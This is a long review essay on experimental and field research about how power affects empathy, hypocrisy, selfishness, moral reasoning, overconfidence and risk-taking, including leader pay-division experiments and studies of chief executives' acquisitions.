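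The conversations between strangers partly fit social distance theory. Students who felt powerful were less interested in making friends, as the theory predicts if they felt less need of other people. But neither student depended on the other, so the conversations did not test the central claim about unequal dependence. The restaurant experiment was even further from testing it, because participants judged the thoughts of an imaginary colleague's friend, and they and the friend had no power over each other. The theory predicts an effect there only if feeling distant from one person makes people feel distant from everyone, so the failed replication is only weak evidence against it.

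### Inability or lack of motive

The most direct evidence that motive matters comes from a 2006 experiment by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park, which varied the goals given to people in powerful roles. Those told to look after their subordinates' well-being paid more attention to them as individuals than those told to improve performance. If power had made people unable to pay this kind of attention, changing their instructions should not have made a difference.

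Worry about losing power may have a similar effect. *Are the powerful really blind to the feelings of others* (2016) argues that people attend to an emotion when it is relevant to their own position. Anger can signal an attack, so it matters to powerful people who are worried about losing power. A department head who never notices when her staff are sad may notice at once when one of them is angry with her, but this selective attention would not be a sign of kindness.

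Inzlicht, one of the researchers who studied motor resonance, also favors an explanation based on motivation. The Varsity reports his view that everyone is capable of empathy but that using it depends on motivation. His experiment can't confirm this, because motor resonance could fall either when people lose interest in others or when their brains become less responsive for some other reason.

A better test would pay people for each emotion they identify correctly. If power only reduces motivation, the payment should bring powerful people up to the level of everyone else. If they still did worse, inability would be a better explanation. Everyone would need to judge the same faces or recordings. In live conversation, powerful people might do worse simply because others conceal things from them.

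On current evidence, lack of motive explains any loss of attention or concern during an experiment better than lack of ability does. None of the results here requires assuming that power makes people unable to understand others, and the meta-analysis found little overall link between power and accuracy. But hour-long experiments can't rule out a slower change. A chief executive who has gone twenty years without needing to guess what her staff are thinking may get worse at it through lack of practice. Her staff may also have learned to hide bad news and agree with her, so she rarely finds out when she has guessed wrong. She might then fail to understand them even when she wants to.

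## Power, cheating and self-serving ethics

A boss who cares little about her employees' feelings may still treat them fairly, so whether power makes people serve themselves at others' expense is a separate question. It covers at least three kinds of conduct. A manager who keeps half of a bonus she shares with her team, as company policy allows, takes more for herself without breaking a rule. If she claims the cost of a taxi she never took, she breaks a rule. If she punishes an employee for a false taxi claim while excusing her own, she is a hypocrite, meaning that she judges others more strictly than herself.

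Power could affect rule-breaking, cheating for personal gain or hypocrisy without affecting the others. A manager who breaks the hiring rules to help a colleague's son may gain nothing. An employee who pads his expenses and thinks it is acceptable for everyone else to do the same is cheating but is not a hypocrite.

### Judging others more strictly

*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) provides the best-known evidence on hypocrisy, from five experiments with 338 Dutch students. Only one experiment measured what people did. In it, 61 students did the recall task. About half of them then rolled two ten-sided dice alone in a cubicle and reported the result, a number from 0 to 99, which determined how many tickets they received in a lottery with prizes of up to €100. Nobody could check what they reported. The other students rated how acceptable it is to claim too much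 for travel expenses.

Among the students who rolled dice, those who had recalled power reported higher numbers than those who had recalled powerlessness, with an effect size of about 0.76. But with only about 15 people in each group, the averages of two honest groups would differ by ten points or more about a third of the time, just by luck. Among the students who judged expenses, those who had recalled power were somewhat stricter, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. Different students did the two tasks, so the experiment didn't show that anyone condemned cheating and then cheated.

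In three further experiments, students rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable it would be, either for themselves or for someone else, to speed when late for an appointment, leave extra earnings off a tax return, or keep an abandoned stolen bicycle. The researchers created power differently each time: with the roles of prime minister and civil servant, the recall task, and a word puzzle. The average ratings were as follows.

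| | Power: own act | Power: another's act | No power: own act | No power: another's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 7.63 | 6.33 | 7.23 | 7.33 |
| Hiding income | 7.57 | 6.63 | 6.84 | 7.70 |
| Keeping the bicycle | 4.43 | 2.93 | 3.16 | 4.70 |

Students with power were more lenient toward themselves than toward others in all three cases. Students without power judged their own speeding the same as other people's and were stricter with themselves about the other two acts. But Lammers and colleagues included no neutral group, and they write that people tend toward hypocrisy by default. If so, the powerful students may have judged as most people do, and powerlessness may have caused the difference.

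In the last experiment, 105 students recalled a situation in which they had or lacked power, either legitimately or illegitimately, and then judged the bicycle case. Those who recalled having legitimate power again rated the act as more acceptable for themselves (6.90) than for others (5.09). Those who recalled having illegitimate power rated it as less acceptable for themselves (3.87) than for others (6.00). The researchers attribute this to entitlement, arguing that people who think they deserve their power feel free to bend rules that they expect others to follow.

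Guilt could also explain the reversal, since writing about a time you had power you shouldn't have had may make you harder on yourself, regardless of any effect of the power itself. The groups had about 13 students each, and the gap among those with legitimate power could be due to chance. In the published cookie experiment, people who received no explanation for their power ate the most, so power of doubtful legitimacy may make people judge themselves more harshly without making them take less.

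### How far to trust these results

Diederik Stapel, the second of the three authors, was Lammers's supervisor and later admitted to fabricating data in other work. Lammers has stated that the Levelt committee, which investigated the fraud, examined all of his work with Stapel and cleared their papers on power. He said that he and other co-authors, not Stapel, had collected the data for those papers. One joint paper on a different subject, racism in legal decisions, contained false data, and Lammers said that its retraction was under way.

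This is Lammers's own account of the investigation, but it is specific, and the committee could easily have contradicted it. It is a good reason not to dismiss the hypocrisy experiments, or the 2009 study of social and personal power, as fabricated, though it doesn't make small experiments more likely to replicate.

Research on cheating in general has a poor record. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, collected 286 test results from 99 articles in a large review of common cheating tasks, such as reporting a private die roll. Of these, 69% were statistically significant, many only barely. From the distribution of results, Bartoš estimated that exact repeats would produce a significant result in the same direction only 38% of the time (95% confidence interval 26% to 49%). He also estimated that only 8% of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished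 ones, would have been significant. The gap between 69% and 8% suggests that researchers did not report most of their nonsignificant results.

Bartoš also looked for articles whose results were too similar. Chance should make the results of separate experiments vary, so a series of results that all land slightly past the significance threshold suggests selective reporting. He found this in 11 of the 61 articles that had more than one result. He coded all the results alone, but his conclusions hardly changed when he replaced a quarter of them with simulated results from sound studies. He stresses that the figures describe the field and aren't grounds for condemning any particular article.

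The same check on the five main results in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* is borderline, since chance would produce results at least that similar about 5% of the time. Five results are too few to show a problem. A preregistered replication with several hundred people in each group would be far more informative.

### Leaders who divide real money

Taking more for oneself is easier to study, because researchers can watch people do it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people actual control over others' pay and, unusually, varied how much control they had. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to pay themselves and either one or three followers, who were sitting in the same room. Some leaders had three options, and others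 had a fourth as well. The options were as follows, in points worth 5.6 cents each.

| | Leader | Follower, if there is one | Each follower, if there are three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish (some leaders only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The followers have no say in the choice. Compared with the standard option, both selfish options give the leader five extra points for every six that the followers lose in total, so the group as a whole ends up with fewer points.

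*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 149 leaders at another European university, who also answered questions about moral dilemmas before dividing the money. The table shows the share of leaders who chose either selfish option in each experiment. The figures for the earlier experiment are estimates from a statistical model, while those for the later one are simple counts.

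| | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

In the original experiment, more followers and more options each raised selfish choices by about 20 percentage points. In the repeat, the fourth option again made a large difference, but the number of followers made almost none. The effect of options was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back 14 leaders from sessions so small that people might have guessed who was paying them.

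An effect of having more followers would also be hard to interpret, because a leader who chooses the selfish option takes 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may therefore have felt they were doing less harm to each person, and compare this to an official who steals a little from every taxpayer.

The fourth option offers a bigger prize. In the repeat, 21 of the 73 leaders with four options chose the selfish one, about the same proportion as leaders with three options (19 of 76). Another 16 took the very selfish option. The extra selfishness therefore came from leaders taking a prize that the others were never offered. Leaders whose morals hadn't changed, but who give in when the prize is big enough, would produce the same pattern.

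Bendahan and colleagues had a different explanation, which they expressed as a formula. If a leader moves x units of money toward himself, his satisfaction is

U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Here L is the money he starts with, l is his gain per unit, and n is the largest amount that others consider acceptable. c(p) is the psychological discomfort that each unit beyond n causes a leader with power p. He will exceed the norm only if c(p) is smaller than l. The researchers assume that c(p) falls as power grows, so someone who would once have felt too guilty to take the money no longer does.

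The experiments can't confirm this assumption because they never measured c(p). Even if c(p) stayed the same for a given amount of harm to each victim, leaders would still take more when the harm was spread over three people. Bendahan and colleagues suggest a better test, which would keep a leader's options toward one follower the same while adding power over other people. If the leader then treated the original follower worse, power would have changed the leader and not just the leader's opportunities.

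### Breaking a standard one has endorsed

The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues also measured whether leaders broke their own standards. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81% said the standard one, 16% the equal one and 3% the selfish one, and the researchers told everyone the results. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. Leaders earned $59 on average, so the stakes were substantial.

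Every leader began with one follower and three options. Seventy-two leaders, chosen at random, received two more followers in the second stage and a very selfish option in the third. The other 96 kept their original power. The table gives the model's estimates of how often leaders chose selfishly.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power increased: never selfish | 40% | 34% | 22% |
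| Power increased: selfish in all five rounds | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Power unchanged: never selfish | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Power unchanged: selfish in all five rounds | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Selfishness rose only among leaders whose power rose. The change after they gained the fourth option was statistically significant, but the change after they gained followers could have been due to chance. This agrees with the later experiment by Giurge and colleagues, where the options mattered but the number of followers didn't.

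Of the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 81% of those with extra power chose selfishly at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of the others. Extra power doesn't explain the whole gap, because the groups already differed in the first stage, when their power was identical. Even without extra power, complete control over one person's pay was enough to lead most of these leaders to break a standard they had just endorsed.

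In a study published in 2012, Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval tested whether people still believed in their standards after acting, which the earlier researchers hadn't asked leaders. Participants described fair ways to divide money, played the games for real a week later, and then described fairness again. Those who changed their principles to fit what they had done were mainly people who had behaved selfishly and had more bargaining power. Such people may soon stop being hypocrites, because their standards come to match their conduct.

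### Testosterone and honesty

Three weeks before the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues measured participants' testosterone from saliva. Extra power increased selfish choices over time in everyone, but the increase was more than twice as steep in people whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average as in people one standard deviation below. Men had over five times as much testosterone as women, so this is largely a comparison of men with women. The researchers controlled for sex and found no sign that the effects differed between men and women. But they could not assign testosterone levels at random, so other traits that go along with testosterone may explain the difference.

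*Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports a similar result from later research, which linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. However, *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a large study of young adults, found that testosterone in hair did not predict how much money people shared with another player who had no say in the split. That study didn't vary power, so it counts against a general link between testosterone and selfishness but doesn't test whether the hormone matters more once people gain power.

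Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire chose selfishly less often at the start, but their scores did not predict how much extra power changed them. With 168 leaders, the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect of honesty. Still, on this evidence, an employer who promoted the most honest candidate would get a leader who behaved better at first, but that advantage might not last as well as the employer expected.

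### Helping, sharing and being seen

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), a meta-analysis of 48 papers containing 106 effects and 14,871 people, found that power had no significant overall effect on helping, donating, cooperating and similar behavior. It included only experiments that temporarily gave people power or a sense of it. The result does not support the idea that power generally makes people selfish, which should also make them less helpful toward people they have no power over.

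The average effect was similar whether studies assigned people roles (-0.10) or asked them to recall having power (-0.03), and neither effect differed reliably from zero. This gives little support to Tost's suggestion that role assignment makes people more considerate than recalling power does.

An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. The variation that Zhu and colleagues report implies that about 80% of the true effects lie between roughly -0.95 and 0.8. Visibility seems to explain some of this variation. Power increased the behavior by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see it. When nobody could see it, the estimated effect was -0.37, though this could be chance. Power also increased helping by 0.72 when an appeal stressed what helpers would gain, but not when it stressed the benefit to others.

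Only ten effects involved visible behavior, which is limited evidence for the natural reading that power makes people generous when generosity benefits them. Four of the five largest probably come from two experiments whose participants the meta-analysis seems to have counted twice, since a dissertation and a journal article list matching sample sizes and proportions of women. The other six effects are all positive, between 0.45 and 1.04, but they come from only two papers. Imada and colleagues also found that recalling power did not change how much people cared about their reputation.

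The data behind the overall result are also inconsistent. For about 20 effects, the published table pairs a negative value with a confidence interval centered on the same value with a positive sign. The researchers may have reversed the values for a legitimate reason, such as a study measuring selfishness instead of generosity, and forgotten to reverse the intervals. But if the positive values are correct, the simple average would rise by about 0.2, and power would look slightly beneficial.

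A newer paper, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), does report a benefit of power. It compared power with status and looked only at helpful acts that could not raise the helper's own status, which excludes the most obvious selfish reason for helping. However, the comparison in the title is only between power and status, so people with power could help more than people with status but little more than people with neither.

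These results don't contradict the experiments with leaders. Donating to charity means giving up one's own money, while a leader who picks the selfish option takes money from people who depend on them. Bendahan's leaders also acted anonymously and gained directly. Power may have little average effect on kindness and still lead many people to take things for themselves when they have the chance.

### Social class

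Many accounts of power and cheating rely on a 2012 paper by Paul Piff and colleagues, *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. As Tobore summarizes it, people of higher class were more likely to break the law while driving, to lie and to cheat. In the driving studies, observers judged drivers' class by their cars. In one laboratory experiment, the researchers had people compare themselves with either the richest or the poorest. Those who compared themselves with the poorest, and so presumably felt higher in rank, took more candy from a jar supposedly meant for children.

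None of this involved control over anyone else. The candy experiment comes closer to causal evidence, but it concerns feeling well off rather than having power.

Later work has also made the claim about class doubtful. In 2015 Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle examined large representative surveys from several countries and found that people of higher class were more likely to donate and volunteer, gave a larger share of their income, and were more trustworthy in an economic game. These results contradict the idea that the rich are generally more selfish, but they don't refute the findings on cheating, since a person may give generously and still lie in a negotiation.

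David Dubois, Derek Rucker and Adam Galinsky published a more specific account the same year. According to Giurge and colleagues, they found that power made people more likely to lie or otherwise act unethically for their own benefit, and less likely to do so for someone else's. If this is right, power strengthens self-interest without weakening respect for rules in general. A powerful person might lie to win a contract for herself but refuse to lie for a friend, while a powerless person might do the opposite.

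### Moral dilemmas

Researchers have also asked how power affects moral reasoning when a rule conflicts with a good outcome. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him would save more lives but break the rule against killing.

Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel reported in 2009 that power made people rely more on rules when a decision didn't affect them, but more on outcomes when the outcome would benefit them. The Jury Expert (2013) describes related findings that people with power judged others more harshly on simple matters, from littering to premarital sex. In complicated cases this difference mostly disappeared, though people with power still judged others more harshly for breaking a rule to achieve a better outcome.

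Answers to such dilemmas are hard to interpret. Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that someone who would push the man may care more about saving lives, care less about the rule against killing, or be more willing to act. Their method separates these explanations by varying each dilemma. In one, a hospital director can stop a virus with a drug that will kill an infected student. The virus is deadly to children and old people in some versions and causes only stomach cramps in others. In still other versions, the rule calls for action instead of forbidding it, because the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment.

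The method estimates three probabilities. C is the chance that a person's answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, N is the chance that it follows the moral rule. If it follows neither, I is the chance that the person prefers to do nothing. When a rule forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the probability of choosing to act is

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

People become more willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they grow more sensitive to consequences (C), less sensitive to moral norms (N), or less inclined toward inaction (I). A single dilemma can't show which of these has changed. Approach-inhibition theory holds that power makes people readier to act, so it most clearly predicts a lower I. An experimenter who used only the trolley dilemma might mistake that readiness for indifference to killing.

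Bertram Gawronski and Skylar Brannon applied this method to power in 2020 and found that power's effect on sensitivity to moral rules depended on how they had created the power. Two preregistered experiments published in 2019 help explain why results conflict. In one, power made people think more carefully, try harder to reconcile competing concerns, and rely more on rules. In the other, these tendencies pushed people's answers in opposite directions, and power had no overall effect on whether they favored rules or outcomes.

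The leaders studied by Giurge and colleagues had power over real people while they answered moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal dose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The researchers scored how much weight leaders gave to principles such as justice and the common good. Leaders with three followers scored about half a standard deviation lower than leaders with one, yet they were no more likely to choose a selfish payout. Across all the leaders, those who gave principles less weight tended to choose more selfishly, but the correlation was only -0.18. How people with power reason about a doctor's decision therefore poorly predicts how they will divide money with their followers.

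## Power, overconfidence and risk-taking in the laboratory and among executives

A leader who takes nothing for herself can still put her employees out of work by buying the wrong company. If power makes people overrate their own judgment, even honest leaders will do damage, and the leaders with the most authority will do the most damage.

### Forms of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy divide overconfidence into three forms. Overestimation is overrating one's performance, ability, control or chance of success. Overplacement is overrating one's rank among others. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. About 64% of the empirical studies they counted examined overestimation, 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision.

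Suppose a chief executive is thinking of buying a rival firm. She overestimates if she expects combining the two firms to save $50 million a year and it saves $20 million. She overplaces herself if she wrongly thinks she would run the rival better than its present managers do. She is overprecise if she is 90% sure that the savings will fall between $45 million and $55 million, although her forecasts are usually off by far more than $5 million. Most people are overprecise. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the right answer less than half the time.

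Optimism, illusory control or a willingness to take risks could also lead the executive to buy the firm, so the purchase alone doesn't show that she was overconfident. Optimism is expecting things to turn out well, including things she can't affect, such as economic growth. Illusory control is believing that she can influence something that depends on chance, which Moore and Healy count as a kind of overestimation. Willingness to take risks is a preference rather than a belief, so she may know that the deal is as likely to fail as to succeed and still prefer it to doing nothing.

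People who overrate themselves in one way often underrate themselves in another. On hard tasks they tend to overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation doesn't involve vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a rough impression of her score, y, and remembers the score she expected beforehand, m. Her best estimate lies between the two. Her estimate of other people's scores stays closer to m, because she knows even less about how they did:

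own score = a·m + (1 − a)·y

others' scores = b·m + (1 − b)·y

Here a and b are between 0 and 1, and b is larger than a. Suppose a is 0.25, b is 0.5, and she expected a score of 5 out of 10. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 9, she will typically guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her own score but still thinks she beat them. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 1, she will typically guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others.

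Leaders usually face harder problems than their staff, so they may overestimate their performance more even if power has no effect on them. A fair test must therefore give powerful and powerless people the same task. Moore and Healy also report that people tend to overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. The head of a firm might then underestimate her influence over her staff and overestimate her influence over the market.

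Someone who is overconfident about one thing may not be overconfident about others. Li (2024) compared people's confidence in forecasting baseball, solving reasoning puzzles and guessing weights, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how researchers ask about it.

### Optimism about risks

*Power, optimism, and risk-taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reports five studies of whether power makes dangers look smaller. In the first two, people who felt powerful, either generally or because the researchers had led them to, judged risks more optimistically than others did. In the third, bringing power to mind without participants noticing affected how much risk they preferred, as did wording the options as gains or as losses. In the fourth, people led to feel powerful were more likely to choose unprotected sex.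 In the fifth, negotiators who felt more powerful revealed more of their interests to the other side, which can help both sides find a deal but also gives the other side something to exploit.

According to Anderson and Galinsky, optimism about the risks explained these effects, while self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out a task, did not. On this account, powerful people take risks because they see little danger, not because they think they are especially skilled. The effects were weaker when powerful people felt responsible, which fits Tost's argument that people who think about how much others depend on them use their power more considerately.

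The evidence that power changes behavior is weaker than the evidence that it changes attitudes. The result on unprotected sex must depend on what students told the researchers, who are very unlikely to have observed it. The negotiators differed in how powerful they felt, not in any power the researchers had assigned, so temperament could explain their openness. A press release on Newswise says that the findings apply to heads of state and chief executives, although the participants were students. This is a large extrapolation, because students lose nothing by misjudging a risk in a questionnaire, and heads of state have advisers whose job is to point out danger.

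Later experiments by Khademi and colleagues and the large replication of the power-posing experiment did not detect an effect on risky choices. But Tyler Sabey, who led the 2025 meta-analysis, told the W. P. Carey School of Business that "people who feel powerful are more inclined to take risks". Both can be right, because people who feel powerful in daily life may have savings or years of getting their way, which an experimenter can't supply in a few minutes.

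### Rolling a die and betting on knowledge

Nathanael Fast, Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2009 that power gives people an illusion of control. In one experiment, participants predicted a die roll and chose whether to roll the die themselves or have someone else do it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll, compared with 58% of the low-power group, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008). Fast calls this choice a classic measure of illusory control, because people want to roll when they feel they can control the outcome.

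But participants gave up nothing by rolling the die, and they may have had other reasons to do it. A participant may find it more fun, may not trust the other person, or may feel like taking charge after thinking about being in charge. She could have any of these reasons without believing that her hand affects the result. A more direct test would ask participants how likely their prediction was to come true, first if they rolled and then if someone else did. Anyone who gave a higher number for her own roll would show illusory control. The two percentages also don't show whether power made people want to roll or powerlessness made them hand over the die.

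The result is hard to reconcile with Anderson and Galinsky's finding that self-efficacy, or belief in one's own abilities, did not explain why powerful people took risks. Someone who thinks she can influence a die presumably has a high opinion of her abilities. Perhaps a general sense of control differs from confidence in a particular skill. If so, researchers need to measure the two separately in the same people.

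Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012) reported in *Power and overconfident decision-making* that power makes people overconfident about the accuracy of what they know, which is a form of overprecision. Three of their five experiments used a recall task, one measured people's power at work, and one assigned people to high- and low-power roles. Powerful participants lost money through overconfident decisions, such as betting on their own knowledge.

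Two of the findings distinguish having power from feeling powerful. In the third experiment, feeling powerful statistically explained the link between power and overconfidence, while mood did not. This differs from Sabey's conclusion that emotion drives most of power's effects on behavior. The fourth experiment measured power at work, and the link disappeared when people were not thinking about their power. A manager thinking about a late train may therefore be no more overconfident than her staff until a meeting reminds her that she is in charge.

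However, losing money on bets is an ambiguous sign of overprecision. Imagine a bet that pays a dollar if an answer is right and costs a dollar if it is wrong. A person who is right 40% of the time will lose 20 cents per bet on average. She may bet because she thinks she is right 70% of the time and so expects to win 40 cents per bet. Or she may know her true odds and enjoy gambling. Anderson and Galinsky's work suggests that power could increase the appetite for risk, so a powerful person could lose more money without being any surer of her answers.

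Asking about one answer at a time also makes it difficult to separate the forms of overconfidence. As Moore and Healy point out, someone who is too sure that a particular answer is right overrates both their performance and the accuracy of their knowledge (overprecision). Researchers could avoid this problem, and the problem of gambling, by asking people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer. If powerful people's ranges contained it 40% of the time and other people's 50% of the time, power would have increased overprecision.

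Rinderknecht, who was not part of the original team, tried to reproduce earlier findings by Fast and colleagues with online workers, and succeeded with an alternative way of making people feel powerful, but not with the recall task. This gives some support to the idea that power raises confidence, but raises doubts about the recall task, which is the method behind most of the evidence. Trying two methods also makes it more likely that one will produce a positive result by chance. A preregistered repeat that used only the successful method would show whether it works reliably.

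### When power can be lost

All these studies treat power as secure, but people in real institutions can lose it, and they often know that a bad decision is how they would. Jon Maner and colleagues accounted for this in two experiments published in 2007. They also measured power motivation, meaning how much a person wants power over others.

In the first experiment, giving people power made those with low power motivation take more risks and those with high power motivation take fewer. In the second, people with high power motivation were again more cautious, but only when they could lose their position. When nothing they chose could affect their power, they took more risks, as did people with low power motivation. Ronay and von Hippel (2010), in *Power, testosterone, and risk‐taking*, accordingly describe the effect of power on risk as depending on how much a person wants power.

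One would expect this of people who value their position. A minister who has worked for twenty years to reach office has more to lose from a failed reform than one who took the job reluctantly. The finding also fits approach-inhibition theory, which holds that insecure power makes people watch for threats. If Maner and colleagues are right, an ambitious person's caution on the way up is weak evidence of how she would behave once nobody could remove her.

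Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion about instability. In a 2012 summary on Social Science Space, they write that people with unstable power and people with stable powerlessness take the most risks. This held for decisions about an organization's future, for a blackjack game and for choices with participants' own money at stake. They argue that people take risks when they have something to lose or nothing to gain, and that secure leaders and subordinates with a chance of promotion are more careful.

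The two sets of results may differ because of how the risky choice itself affects who keeps power. Suppose a department head will lose her post if this quarter's sales fall. A safe plan protects her, so she should avoid gambles. But if she expects to lose the post unless sales rise sharply, a gamble is her best chance of staying. If the decision has no bearing on her post, neither reason applies, and any effect of instability must come from something else, such as stress. An experiment could test this by telling leaders how each outcome would affect their position.

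Both teams agree that security matters, so a study that gives participants power without specifying whether they can lose it omits an important condition. Managers in a half-hour experiment have nothing to fear from their staff or superiors afterwards, so in this one respect they are more like a ruler for life than a chief executive whom a board can dismiss.

### Chief executives who hold their options too long

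Chief executives have actual power and make decisions that cost billions, but most studies compare them with each other rather than with people who have less power. If the powerful ones are confident, power may have made them so, confidence may have helped them get the job, or success may have given them good reason to be confident.

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions*, inferred overconfidence from how the chief executives of 394 large American firms managed their own money between 1980 and 1994. Firms often pay chief executives partly in options, each of which gives the right to buy a share at its price on the day of the grant. An executive can typically use an option from four years after the grant until it expires at ten years. If the share price has risen from $50 to $100 since the grant, an executive who uses the option and sells the share at once makes a profit of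 $50.

An outside investor would usually sell an option rather than exercise it early, but a chief executive isn't allowed to sell hers or to offset the risk by betting against her firm's shares. Her salary, reputation and much of her wealth already depend on the firm, so once the share price has risen enough, she should exercise the options and put the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate looked for executives who, at least once, held an option until its last year even though the share price was at least 40% above the exercise price at the start of that year. They calculated this threshold for a person who is fairly averse to risk and has two thirds of her wealth in the firm. The exact threshold hardly matters, because the median option held this long began its last year with the share price 253% above the exercise price.

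Firms run by these late exercisers made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 years (16%), compared with 343 of 3,249 years (11%) for other firms, which makes the odds 65% higher. The pattern remained when Malmendier and Tate compared different chief executives of the same firm. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never held an option until it expired and made no acquisitions in four years. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some options until they expired and made four acquisitions in eleven years.

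Investors also thought less of the late exercisers' deals. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market if a late exerciser was in charge, and by 0.12% otherwise. (One passage of the paper gives the second figure as 0.27%, but the reported gap of 0.78 percentage points fits 0.12%.) The gap grew to 1.12 points when Malmendier and Tate accounted for the type of deal, how the firm paid for it and several features of the executive and the board. Investors can misjudge a deal at first, but such errors would produce this gap only if investors underrated late exercisers' deals relative to other deals.

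Confidence seems a better explanation for holding options than private good news about the firm. On average, the executives would have earned slightly more by exercising their options a year earlier and investing the money in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The link with acquisitions was also clear only among those who lost by waiting, although the difference between them and those who gained could be due to chance. Laziness is also an unlikely explanation, since more than two thirds of the executives who exercised late had made other trades in their portfolios during the previous two years.

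A taste for risk is harder to rule out. Malmendier and Tate argue that executives who merely like risk would have no reason to prefer paying with cash, or to prefer buying firms in other industries, since such purchases spread risk. Late exercisers were especially likely to buy firms in other industries, but their preference for cash was weak and was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other differences. The stronger argument is based on the reaction of investors, who have no reason to mind a risky deal if the expected return is high enough. But an executive who likes risk enough to accept a bad return for it could still produce the same results.

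Malmendier and Tate also measured confidence without using options. They counted the articles in five leading business publications that called each chief executive "confident" or "optimistic", and those that used words such as "cautious", "frugal" and "steady". Executives whom the press called confident were more likely to hold their options too long, and the main results held when press descriptions replaced the options measure. Journalists may call an executive confident because she buys companies, but articles that used confident words were no more likely to be about mergers than articles that used cautious ones.

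The executives' overconfidence is a form of overestimation, since they seem to expect higher returns than they can produce. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, warns against explaining such deals by the finding that most people think they drive better than average, because that is overplacement. Because of the hard-task effect, almost anybody in charge of a merger might overestimate its returns. Mergers are difficult to judge, and shareholders of buying firms lost more than $220 billion at the announcement of bids between 1980 and 2001. Malmendier and Tate's comparison avoids this problem because all the executives they studied faced the same kind of decision.

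Malmendier and Tate's data give little reason to think that holding power made these executives overconfident. If confidence grew with years in charge, executives who exercised their options late should have served longer. They had, but only under a definition that requires someone to hold an option for about ten years. Under a second definition, based on options with five years left, which does not require such a long stay in office, the correlation between late exercise and years as chief executive was -0.01. The link between late exercise and acquisitions was also largely unchanged after accounting for whether the chief executive was also chairman and president, a rough measure of power within the firm. Neither result rules out a sudden change on taking office, because the researchers had no measure of the same people's confidence before they became chief executives.

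Past success doesn't explain the difference either. The second definition compares only executives whose share price had risen by at least 67% since they received their options, so all of them had recent success. Those who didn't cash in their options bought more companies than those who did. Selection or temperament remains a plausible explanation, but the paper doesn't test whether confident managers are more likely to become chief executives.

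### Praise, premiums and narcissism

Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick had given success a larger role in a 1997 study of 106 large acquisitions. A buyer usually pays a premium over a firm's stock market value; paying $130 million for a firm worth $100 million, for example, is a premium of 30%. They found that premiums were larger when the buying firm had recently performed well, when the press had recently praised its chief executive, and when the chief executive scored higher on a measure of self-importance. They regarded these three factors as signs of hubris, or exaggerated self-confidence.

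The link was stronger where the board was less vigilant, as judged by whether many directors were company insiders and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. Greater hubris and higher premiums went with greater losses for shareholders. This suggests that power lets confident executives act on their confidence, whether or not it also makes them more confident. Success and praise may produce the confidence, and a weak board may leave the executive free to act on it.

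However, good recent performance is only an indirect sign of hubris. A successful firm has more money to spend and may be able to get more out of the firm it buys, so it can sensibly pay more. Sellers who know this may also hold out for a higher price. The losses to shareholders suggest that the higher premiums weren't sensible on average, but they don't show that pride led executives to overpay.

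*Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) reports that celebrity chief executives tend to pay smaller premiums, not larger ones, but pay more when their firm's earlier performance differs from the industry average. If fame only inflated executives' opinions of themselves, famous executives should overpay in ordinary times too. Executives with a reputation to protect may instead be careful as long as their position is comfortable, like Maner's power-motivated participants.

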